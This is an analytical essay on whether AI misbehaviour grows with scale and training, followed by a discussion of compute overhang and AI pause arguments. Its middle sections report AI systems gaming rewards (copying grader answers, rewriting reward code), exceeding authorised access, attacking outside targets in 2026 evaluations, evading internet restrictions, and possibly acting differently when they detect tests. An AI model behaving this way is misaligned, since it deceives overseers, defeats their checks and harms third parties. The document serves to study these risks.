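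Larger models also know more facts, which could explain their resistance even if they defer to users as much as smaller models do. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate knowledge from deference. They define a model's firmness as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives its own answer to the probability it gives the user's. The "push" is how much the user's suggestion reduces firmness. A model that gives its own answer 60% and the user's 20% starts with a firmness of 1.1, while one that gives them 90% and 5% starts with 2.9. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the user influenced both equally.

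Yao's team tested 13 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at different stages of training, so size was nearly constant. Every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason, but every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often, even when it had held them just as firmly. Post-training therefore caused much of the tendency to give up an answer after an objection, without any increase in size.

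Other comparisons find no consistent effect of size:

- In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed greatly from one another.
- In *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025), most models that process images became more sycophantic as they grew, although some of this may have been confusion over trick questions.
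- In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model was sycophantic, but models released since 2024 showed only a small upward trend that could easily be chance.

Perez's finding therefore doesn't support a general rule that larger models flatter more. The type of question and the training after pretraining seem to matter at least as much as size.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually can't ask people to judge every answer. Instead, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has flaws, the first model can exploit them, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse.

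Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices, and the team trained language models against these imperfect copies. The true reward followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

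where R is the gain in true reward and d is the distance between the trained model and its starting point. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how different the two models' probabilities over answers are. The constant α sets the initial benefit of training, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β).

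Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. With α set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives:

| β | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 28.0 |

So a larger reward model lets developers train for longer before the damage starts, and produces a better result. Gao's team also studied a simpler method, in which the reward model picks the best of *n* answers. With this method, the true reward follows d(α − βd), which falls faster after its peak. They fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

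Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect. With the reward model held fixed, models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance and exploited the reward model by about the same amount. This is fairly direct evidence, though from only two sizes, that size alone doesn't worsen the problem. Gao's team also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

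Later work broadly supports Gao's findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated one training run with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the same weak automatic grader. As in Gao's experiment, the larger models produced better answers but still exploited the grader, and the share of newly earned credit that a stronger panel of judges rejected grew at a similar rate in all three.

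The amount of human feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence, equal to d². The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters very well. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm of M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Their theory assumes that the quality of one answer tells you nothing about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic if a pretrained reward model already understands a good deal about what people want. But it does suggest that developers who scale RL without improving the feedback will run into over-optimisation.

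### Cheating by agents

When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, a model can sometimes satisfy the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks using computer tools. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them instead of analysing the data.

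The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network of 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, cheated in 13.9%. Size can't explain this difference, but RL may not be the only cause, because the two models' post-training differed in other ways too. RL also doesn't always lead to a high rate of cheating, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat at all on the standard tasks.

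Thaman also tested the effect of access separately, without changing the models. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing files the models didn't need, cut cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate. Much of the cheating therefore depended on what the models could access.

Evidence on whether reward hacking increases with model size is mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, nearly all models passed the tests they could see, and stronger models did better on hidden tests. The paper counts the gap between the two scores as reward hacking, and by this measure stronger models hack less. But a weak model that tries to write a general program and fails, without exploiting the tests, would also have a large gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one environment, where hacking appeared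 only above a certain model size. Both results could be right, since a model needs some ability to find a loophole and more ability to solve the task without one.

Task difficulty may matter more than either. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. It also found that a model that could remember earlier games tended to hack again once it had started. Because people give more capable models harder work, a larger model could cheat less on any given task and still cheat as often as its predecessor in practice.

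These experiments don't reliably show how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against inferring an effect of scale from rates measured on different models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ. Some of the more alarming results also come from unusual training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment that trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. In under 1% of new cases, the models then rewrote the code that set their reward. Further training didn't eliminate the behaviour, but nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce it.

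### Whether larger models fail consistently

A model that makes the same harmful choice every time is dangerous in a different way from one that errs at random. People who fear an AI takeover usually have the first kind in mind, a system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of failure becomes more common by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

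error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. An invented example shows how this can change:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |

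The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but a greater share of its remaining errors are erratic.

The main comparison of model sizes tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on exam questions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more erratic errors on the hardest ones, although Hägele's team call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger models learned the right target more quickly than they learned to move towards it consistently.

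Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. Across exam questions, software tasks and safety questions, models were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average over actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

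Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this for mistakes on hard tasks that have a correct answer. They acknowledge that it is much weaker evidence about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing. As those models became more capable, their errors would vary less and they would fail less often to do what they were trained to do, so most of the remaining error would be consistent and come from the reward. Gao's curves show this kind of error past their peak, where further training lowers the true reward.

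### Recognising a test

All these measurements would be less trustworthy if models behaved better when they could tell they were being tested. To check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity which of the two a prompt comes from. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) did this with 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy rose with model size along a power law, the kind of curve that scaling laws use for loss.

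*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this law on 11 models from three families and found that it didn't hold within families. Among Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, accuracy either varied irregularly with size or declined. This is a serious problem for the original result, because a trend across mixed families can come from differences between the families. The earlier study also used the best probe for each model, which may have favored larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from.

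The later study did find a change with scale in those two families. The signal was strongest in the later layers of small models and the earlier layers of large ones. But the probe results didn't match how the models behaved, so neither study shows that larger models are more likely to hide bad behaviour during tests. The studies still give developers a reason to make tests realistic.

### Cyber capabilities and the incidents of 2026

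Hacking is the dangerous capability that has grown most clearly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that results on its cyber tasks were running above the trend since 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. In September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the next level up, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached (*Path to Astra*, 2026). These classifications apply to finished systems, so they don't show how much of the increase came from pretraining, RL or better tools.

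The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. This reduces what ordinary users can do with it, but the model still has the capability, and refusing a user's request is different from staying within limits when working on its own.

The institute also tested that second kind of behaviour by running an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

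This is better evidence than most, because both models faced the same kind of test. But the figures count completed attacks, which require both willingness and skill. If Sol had tried just as often but succeeded about a fifth as often, the results would look the same. Knowing the number of attempts would help separate willingness from skill.

In one of several real incidents, in July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation. It intended to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. This looks like reward hacking on a large scale. It is also some evidence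 against the idea that failures will be mostly erratic, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same end. However, the agents were influencing each other, so they weren't hundreds of independent cases.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

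Access clearly played a part in all of these incidents, because a model in a properly sealed environment can't reach anyone else's systems. Capability did too, since a much weaker model would probably have failed to get in. RL is a plausible cause of the agents' focus on their scores, given Thaman's comparison of the DeepSeek models. But these incidents weren't controlled experiments, so to separate the causes, a developer would have to test smaller models, and models with less RL, in the same environment with the same access. It would also have to report how many runs went without trouble, because three breaches in a few hundred runs would suggest a much higher propensity than three in several million.

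OpenAI's decision about Astra's successor depended on the model's propensity to overstep its limits. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, despite its Critical rating. The newer model's failure is evidence that models don't automatically get better at respecting limits as they improve. Without results for both models on the same tests, it is harder to say whether they are getting worse.

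## Whether holding back now leads to a sudden jump later

When a developer holds back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the chips, money and ideas that would have gone into its successors still exist. Some people who fear advanced AI oppose a pause because they expect this overhang to cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.

### What counts as an overhang

People use the word in so many ways that *Taboo “compute overhang”* asks writers to define it or avoid it. It suggests that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this in orders of magnitude, which gives

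overhang = log₁₀(C₁ / C₀)

C₀ is the compute of the largest training run so far. C₁ is the compute of the largest run a developer could do soon if it wanted to and the law allowed it, so chips that would take five years to buy and install don't count. The overhang is the gap between the two. If C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and C₁ is 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. A cap on training runs stops C₀ from growing, but C₁ may keep rising.

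C₁ depends on money as well as chips, since a developer may be able to afford a much larger training run than it has tried. Techniques can also go unused. *Computing Overhang* describes the case where a new algorithm uses existing computers far more efficiently than older ones. Researchers may have tested that algorithm only in small models, or nobody may have found it yet.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses an older definition, which concerns running AI rather than training it. If enough chips to run many powerful systems already exist when someone writes the software for the first one, many copies could appear almost at once. A comment on AI Impacts' later page estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about 8, so the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies. This mismatch grows with scale because a model three times as large needs about three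 times the data, so it takes about nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run.

Finally, a trained model may have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. This is different from what OpenAI now calls the "capability overhang". *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase for the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it, and *Ending the capability overhang* compares what the tools can do with what typical users do with them. A pause would probably narrow that gap by giving people time to learn to use the models they already had.

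Scaling uses up only some of these stocks:

| Unused stock | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|
| Chips available for larger training runs | Uses it up |
| Money developers could spend but haven't | Uses it up |
| Known techniques missing from large runs | Uses it up only if developers adopt them |
| Better algorithms nobody has found | Leaves it in place |
| Abilities latent in trained models | Pretraining adds to it, RL draws it down |
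| Chips able to run many copies of a model | Adds to it |

So someone who wants developers to keep scaling in order to avoid an overhang has a reasonable argument about idle chips and unspent money. The argument is much weaker for undiscovered algorithms, and for copies it points the other way. (Chips bought for language models might also later serve a new design.)

### The argument in four premises

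The case against a pause requires all of the following:

1. Inputs to AI keep accumulating while developers hold back.
2. The restraint ends, and ends abruptly.
3. Developers then use the accumulated inputs quickly.
4. A quick rise in capabilities is more dangerous than the same rise spread over several years.

Even if all four are true, a pause could be worthwhile because it also delays dangerous AI. It would do more harm than good only if the harm from the overhang outweighed the benefit of that delay.

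Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from a fast takeoff. Researchers make models safer by testing them, choosing a correction and testing again. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, they can do this many times, with help from earlier models they already trust. After a sudden jump in capability, the new model might be much smarter than every person and AI checking it, so researchers might get only one attempt.

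Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals would restrict training but not research into better chips, which have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Governments could soften the jump by lifting the pause in stages, but Belrose doubted they would, because the pressure to lift it all at once would grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

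Those hardware gains alone wouldn't cause a frightening jump. A 16-fold gain after ten years is much smaller than the hundredfold step between earlier GPT releases. Belrose also argued that fast takeoff is unlikely by default, partly because returns to compute diminish, as they still would after a pause. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 16 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss only from 1.94 to 1.85. That reduction could still matter, but a much larger jump would also require better algorithms or higher spending.

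### A three-year pause, worked through

One participant in the online debate over pauses included all three factors and got a far larger number for a pause of just three years. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was about four times as good at running models as the 3090. Three more generations at that rate would give 4³, or 64, times as much compute for the same money. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so the participant allowed them another factor of 64. The largest training runs had been growing threefold a year. Taking a more cautious doubling for spending gives a factor of 8 over three years. The total is

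64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

This can't be right as an estimate of the growth a pause would store up. It would require effective compute to grow 32-fold a year for three years, since 32³ is 32,768. John Crox, as described earlier, estimated actual growth without any pause at 10.7-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over three years. For the larger figure to be right, developers who paused would have to end up far ahead of where they would have been if they had never stopped.

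The hardware factor is the most exaggerated. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take about six or seven years rather than three. A card that runs models four times as fast also doesn't necessarily give four times as much training per dollar. At Belrose's rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, three years gives a factor of about 2.3.

The factor for algorithms is better supported. Crox puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 200% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 27 over three years. But developers achieved that rate while free to train large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown with scale, so a ban on large runs might make similar improvements harder to find.

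Growth in spending is harder to estimate. The threefold growth in the example looks like growth in training compute, which has been three- or fourfold a year, rather than growth in dollars spent. Part of the growth in compute came from cheaper chips, which the example has already counted. The spending factor could be 1 if investors lost interest during a pause, or as high as 8 if customers kept paying for existing models and developers saved up for the next ones.

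| Factor over three years | Original example | Using the rates above |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 2.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Spending | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Total | about 33,000 | about 60 to 500 |

A 60- to 500-fold jump would still be large, but it would leave developers short of the 1,200-fold increase they would have reached without stopping. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out chips that developers could move to training from other work.

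A developer that could do a training run 10,000 times larger than its last one also wouldn't have to scale up in one step. It could first do a trial run 100 times larger, which would add only 1% to the cost of the full run and might reveal problems. A cautious developer would do this, but one racing a rival might not wait long enough to learn much from the trial.

There is some evidence that developers take time to use up spare money. In 2020, by one estimate, OpenAI had spent about $5 million on compute for GPT-3, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each had research budgets of about $20 billion a year. The person who made this comparison expected projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, nobody had publicly announced one that used close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-4 didn't appear until almost three years after GPT-3. Besides having the money, developers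 had to build the clusters, learn to train at that scale and become confident that the result would be worth the cost.

AI Impacts similarly argues that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. It also asks how much weaker a GPT-4-sized model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. The weaker that model would have been, the less a developer could gain after a pause just by making its next run much larger.

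### How a pause would affect chips, research and staff

The main reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would reduce the inputs to AI progress as well as leave them unused. AI companies are major buyers of chips, so if they couldn't use more chips for training, chipmakers would expect to sell fewer, invest less in new designs and build fewer factories. Fewer investors would fund AI research and fewer students would enter the field. After the pause, many of the skipped steps would have to happen in order, because chipmakers need factories before they can make the chips, and AI companies need the chips before they can fill data centres.

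AI Impacts adds that AI progress normally speeds up further AI progress. Better models help with research, earn revenue, attract investment and staff, and generate useful data. A pause would weaken all these effects, so AI would be unlikely to catch up fully to where it would have been without one.

The jump also does harm only if it's faster than the progress it replaces. Suppose that without a pause, developers would take two years to go from AI that is nearly dangerous to AI that could take over. If that step also took two years after a pause, safety researchers would lose no time with the most capable models. If the accumulated stock cut it to six months, they would lose 18 months with those models, but they would have gained the years of the pause to work with weaker ones. Whether that is a net loss depends on how useful each kind of time is. The loss would be smaller if takeoff was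 going to be fast anyway, because there would be less time near the end for an overhang to take away.

Defenders of the overhang argument answer that much of the demand for chips comes from uses other than training the largest models, such as video games and running existing models for customers in 2023. They also say that a shortage partly reflects how long it takes to build factories, so lower demand might not slow production much. And they argue that a pause of a few years might not discourage students, especially those who expect it to end.

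Video games are now a much weaker reason to expect continued chip development. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reports that data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or about 93%, so chip development now depends heavily on AI. Demand for running existing models has become a much stronger reason, because customers would keep using those models if training were capped. But companies buy some of their chips because they expect better models, and a cap might lead them to cancel those orders.

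The risk of a sudden jump therefore depends heavily on the type of pause. A cap on only the largest training runs would let chip sales, smaller experiments and most algorithm research continue, and much of the stock would keep growing. New companies could also use the time to catch up with the leaders and then race them once the cap ended. A broad halt that included chip development would add much less to the stock, but governments would find it much harder to agree on and enforce.

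If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding a cap on large training runs, the pause would fail while still in force, rather than lead to a jump after it ended. This risk is greatest if governments wait to pause until AI can nearly do AI research by itself, because a small improvement in algorithms might then be enough to build such a model.

### How a pause might end

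A stable cap that nobody can evade produces no jump, because developers never get to use the stock. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could disappear suddenly. The cap could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after seeing a rival country pull ahead.

The last of these seems the most dangerous, because governments would probably raise spending at the same time. The spending factor in the three-year example would then be closer to 8 than to 1, and developers would have little patience for trial runs.

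Governments could instead raise the cap in steps. If three years of restraint had built up a 500-fold gap, a cap that rose fourfold every six months would take more than two years to close it, and longer still because inputs would keep growing in the meantime. Belrose is right that politicians might not stick to such a schedule, but that is as much a reason to write the schedule into the original law as a reason not to pause.

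### The search for earlier examples

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have jumped after interruptions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. It found no good example in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's inputs kept improving, and progress then quickly caught up with its old trend.

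The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record then rose extremely quickly for two years. It didn't quite catch up with the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people had money to spend on record attempts, so in a more important field someone might have used a jet engine much sooner.

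Progress in fibre-optic cables matches the expected curve even better, since it was steady, then paused, then rapidly caught up. But the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes at once, whereas most other transitions required one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as engineers exhausted one design and moved to another. These cases show that a new design can bring a sudden improvement, but they aren't evidence about bans.

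Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was imposed from outside the industry. Industrial methods improved in the meantime, so producers might have returned with much cheaper drinks. AI Impacts couldn't find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices fell suddenly.

Supporters of nuclear power don't expect the kind of catch-up that some people predict for AI after a pause. Nuclear construction costs were falling in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters argue that looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, returning them to about their earlier level. Catching up to where the 1960s trend would be today would require a cut by a factor of about a million. This is only evidence of what experts find plausible, because nobody has removed the regulations to see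 what would happen.

AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. This may be because governments rarely lift restrictions completely, bans drive away investors and skilled people, and a pause reduces demand for the inputs. For example, when scientists temporarily banned recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later.

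In the online discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The treaty limited battleships, and aircraft kept improving while it was in force. Counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the participant calculated that American carrier strength rose more than eightfold during the Second World War. The piece's author looked into the wider data on naval tonnage and found it too unreliable to use, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and wouldn't otherwise have had 30 of them in 1945, with or without the treaty.

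That objection convincingly explains what caused the build-up. But an AI pause could also end because of a conflict, and the naval case shows how quickly a rich country can expand once it stops economising.

The absence of examples makes a jump less likely, but not by a huge amount. Very few technologies have gone through an outside interruption that later ended completely while their inputs kept improving, so there weren't many chances to find an overhang. Land speed records also differ from AI because cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines could keep improving without them, while AI now accounts for most of Nvidia's business.

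### The stock in 2026

Developers today don't seem to have many chips or much money sitting idle. A chip shortage had already limited GPT-5's pretraining. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the previous year's $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). An eightfold rise, as in the three-year example, was easy to imagine in 2023 but would be very hard to achieve now, because it would bring the total to $5.8 trillion, nearly a fifth of the yearly output of the US economy.

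A single training run could still grow faster than total spending if a developer moved chips to it from other work, but power limits that growth. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, takes 2 kilowatts and does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the whole site could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run a hundred times larger would need about 95 gigawatts, unless the developer used more efficient chips or trained for longer.

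If a pause began now, little compute for training would be unused at first. The amount would grow as companies finished the data centres they had already planned, and they could also switch a large number of chips from serving customers to training. Better algorithms and latent abilities are harder to measure, and a shortage of chips doesn't limit them in the same way.

Developers tried some short pauses in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until the 28th. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167 on its Capabilities Index, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14 since September 2024.

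No obvious jump followed the pause, but this is a weak test of the overhang argument. Astra already existed when the pause began. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year rises by only about 10% in two weeks, so even if all of OpenAI's work had stopped, the corresponding gain on Epoch AI's index would be roughly half a point, far too small to notice.

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the company had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Three weeks after the post, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where the best models had scored 53 earlier that month. This looks more like a jump, but the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began long before the pause.

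OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering most training and tool use by its most capable models. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, before the end of the month, so the best available models kept improving during the pause. It might have been a better test of whether holding back leads to a sudden jump if the whole industry had joined.

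## Whether faster progress now buys more useful time later

Some people who fear a jump after a pause argue for using up the spare chips, money and ideas sooner. AGI would then arrive earlier, but progress just before it might be slower, giving people more time with the models that matter most for safety. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time the slowdown adds and how much more useful that time is than the time lost.

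### OpenAI's position in 2023

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because society could adapt and governments could write rules while the stakes were fairly low. Altman sorted possible futures by the time until AGI (short or long timelines) and the speed of takeoff (slow or fast). He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" because they would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang.

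Even under this plan, OpenAI expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might eventually have to agree to limit how quickly they increased training compute.

A LessWrong post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to fill in the reasoning. The two people who wrote it had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept the case themselves. They thought it needed four premises:

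1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it.
4. People can get through short timelines and a slow takeoff safely.

The case for hurrying depends on the second premise, that waiting would make takeoff faster. The post accepts that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Waiting could speed up takeoff by creating an overhang or by worsening coordination. In 2023, a handful of Western labs led the field, most of them said they took AI risk seriously, and training needed so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more labs, including Chinese ones, and the newcomers might be less cautious.

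Like Belrose's argument for small steps, the fourth premise relies on using each generation of models to help align the next. It also assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it. One commenter doubted that people could evaluate a system smarter than they are. If the fourth premise is false, OpenAI's path could be extremely dangerous even if it is the safest one available.

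Another commenter objected that companies can choose whether to accelerate but can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter a lot, and the chance is 50% if companies accelerate and 5% if they don't. Acceleration then gives an average chance of 25%, compared with 3% for restraint. Acceleration would be the better choice even if the second world had only a 3% probability. But that result depends almost entirely on the assumption that acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50% in the second world, which the two sides dispute.

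### Christiano's arithmetic

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano used rough numbers to describe this trade-off for language-model agents, which break a task into steps that people can understand and use a language model for each step. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on agents, a small extra investment could later improve agents very quickly. Improving agents now would use up some of those easy gains.

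Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now returns *r* days later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much as a present one. Then

net benefit = r × v − 1

and the trade breaks even when r × v = 1. Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 for agents and that v was about 2, which is exactly the break-even point. He was sympathetic to values of r anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes a lot within that range. The table shows the effect of a 100-day acceleration when v is 2:

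| r | Later days returned | How much sooner AGI arrives | Net benefit, in present days | v needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 days | −60 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 days | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 days | +80 | 1.1 |

Christiano expected v to be high because technical work on risk would increase radically as AI became dangerous, and researchers could study failures in systems closer to the ones they worried about. He thought a day of policy progress in 2023 was already far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. If v reached 8, the trade would break even with an r of 0.125.

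He was ambivalent about the net effect and hesitant about speeding up agents to improve safety. He also strongly discouraged people from working on this for safety reasons, because other researchers would already be looking for the same improvements.

### Why returned time differs between inputs

If every input to AI progress moved forward by a day, AGI would arrive one day sooner and none of that time would be regained later. Christiano infers that r must average zero across all inputs, so if it is positive for some, it must be negative for others. For example, if software and hardware each accounted for half of progress and r were 0.5 for software, it would have to be −0.5 for hardware. Speeding up hardware by 100 days would then bring AGI 150 days closer. If v were 2, that loss would be worth 200 present days.

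He expects r to be lower where investment is already high and higher for neglected techniques, because developers can easily spend more on those later and would have found the easy improvements anyway. He guesses that r is above zero for software and for spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. A chip factory built early keeps adding to the supply of chips, and other kinds of progress can build on that supply.

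This matters because scaling uses both existing chips and new ones. Christiano argues that if labs bought every available chip today, they would get a boost from training bigger models the next year. The boost after that would require chipmakers to produce more chips, and the one after that would require new factories, so progress would slow. Buying up existing chips can therefore give back some time later. Paying for more factories would do the opposite, because it would remove a limit that would have slowed progress. The big technology companies' enormous spending on data centres in 2026 does both, so his argument supports that spending weakly at best.

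Since r averages zero, the formula also doesn't support speeding up AI in general. Accelerating everything equally doesn't create any more later time, however valuable that time is. A defender of OpenAI's 2023 position has to say which input to accelerate and why developers would otherwise have caught up on it quickly.

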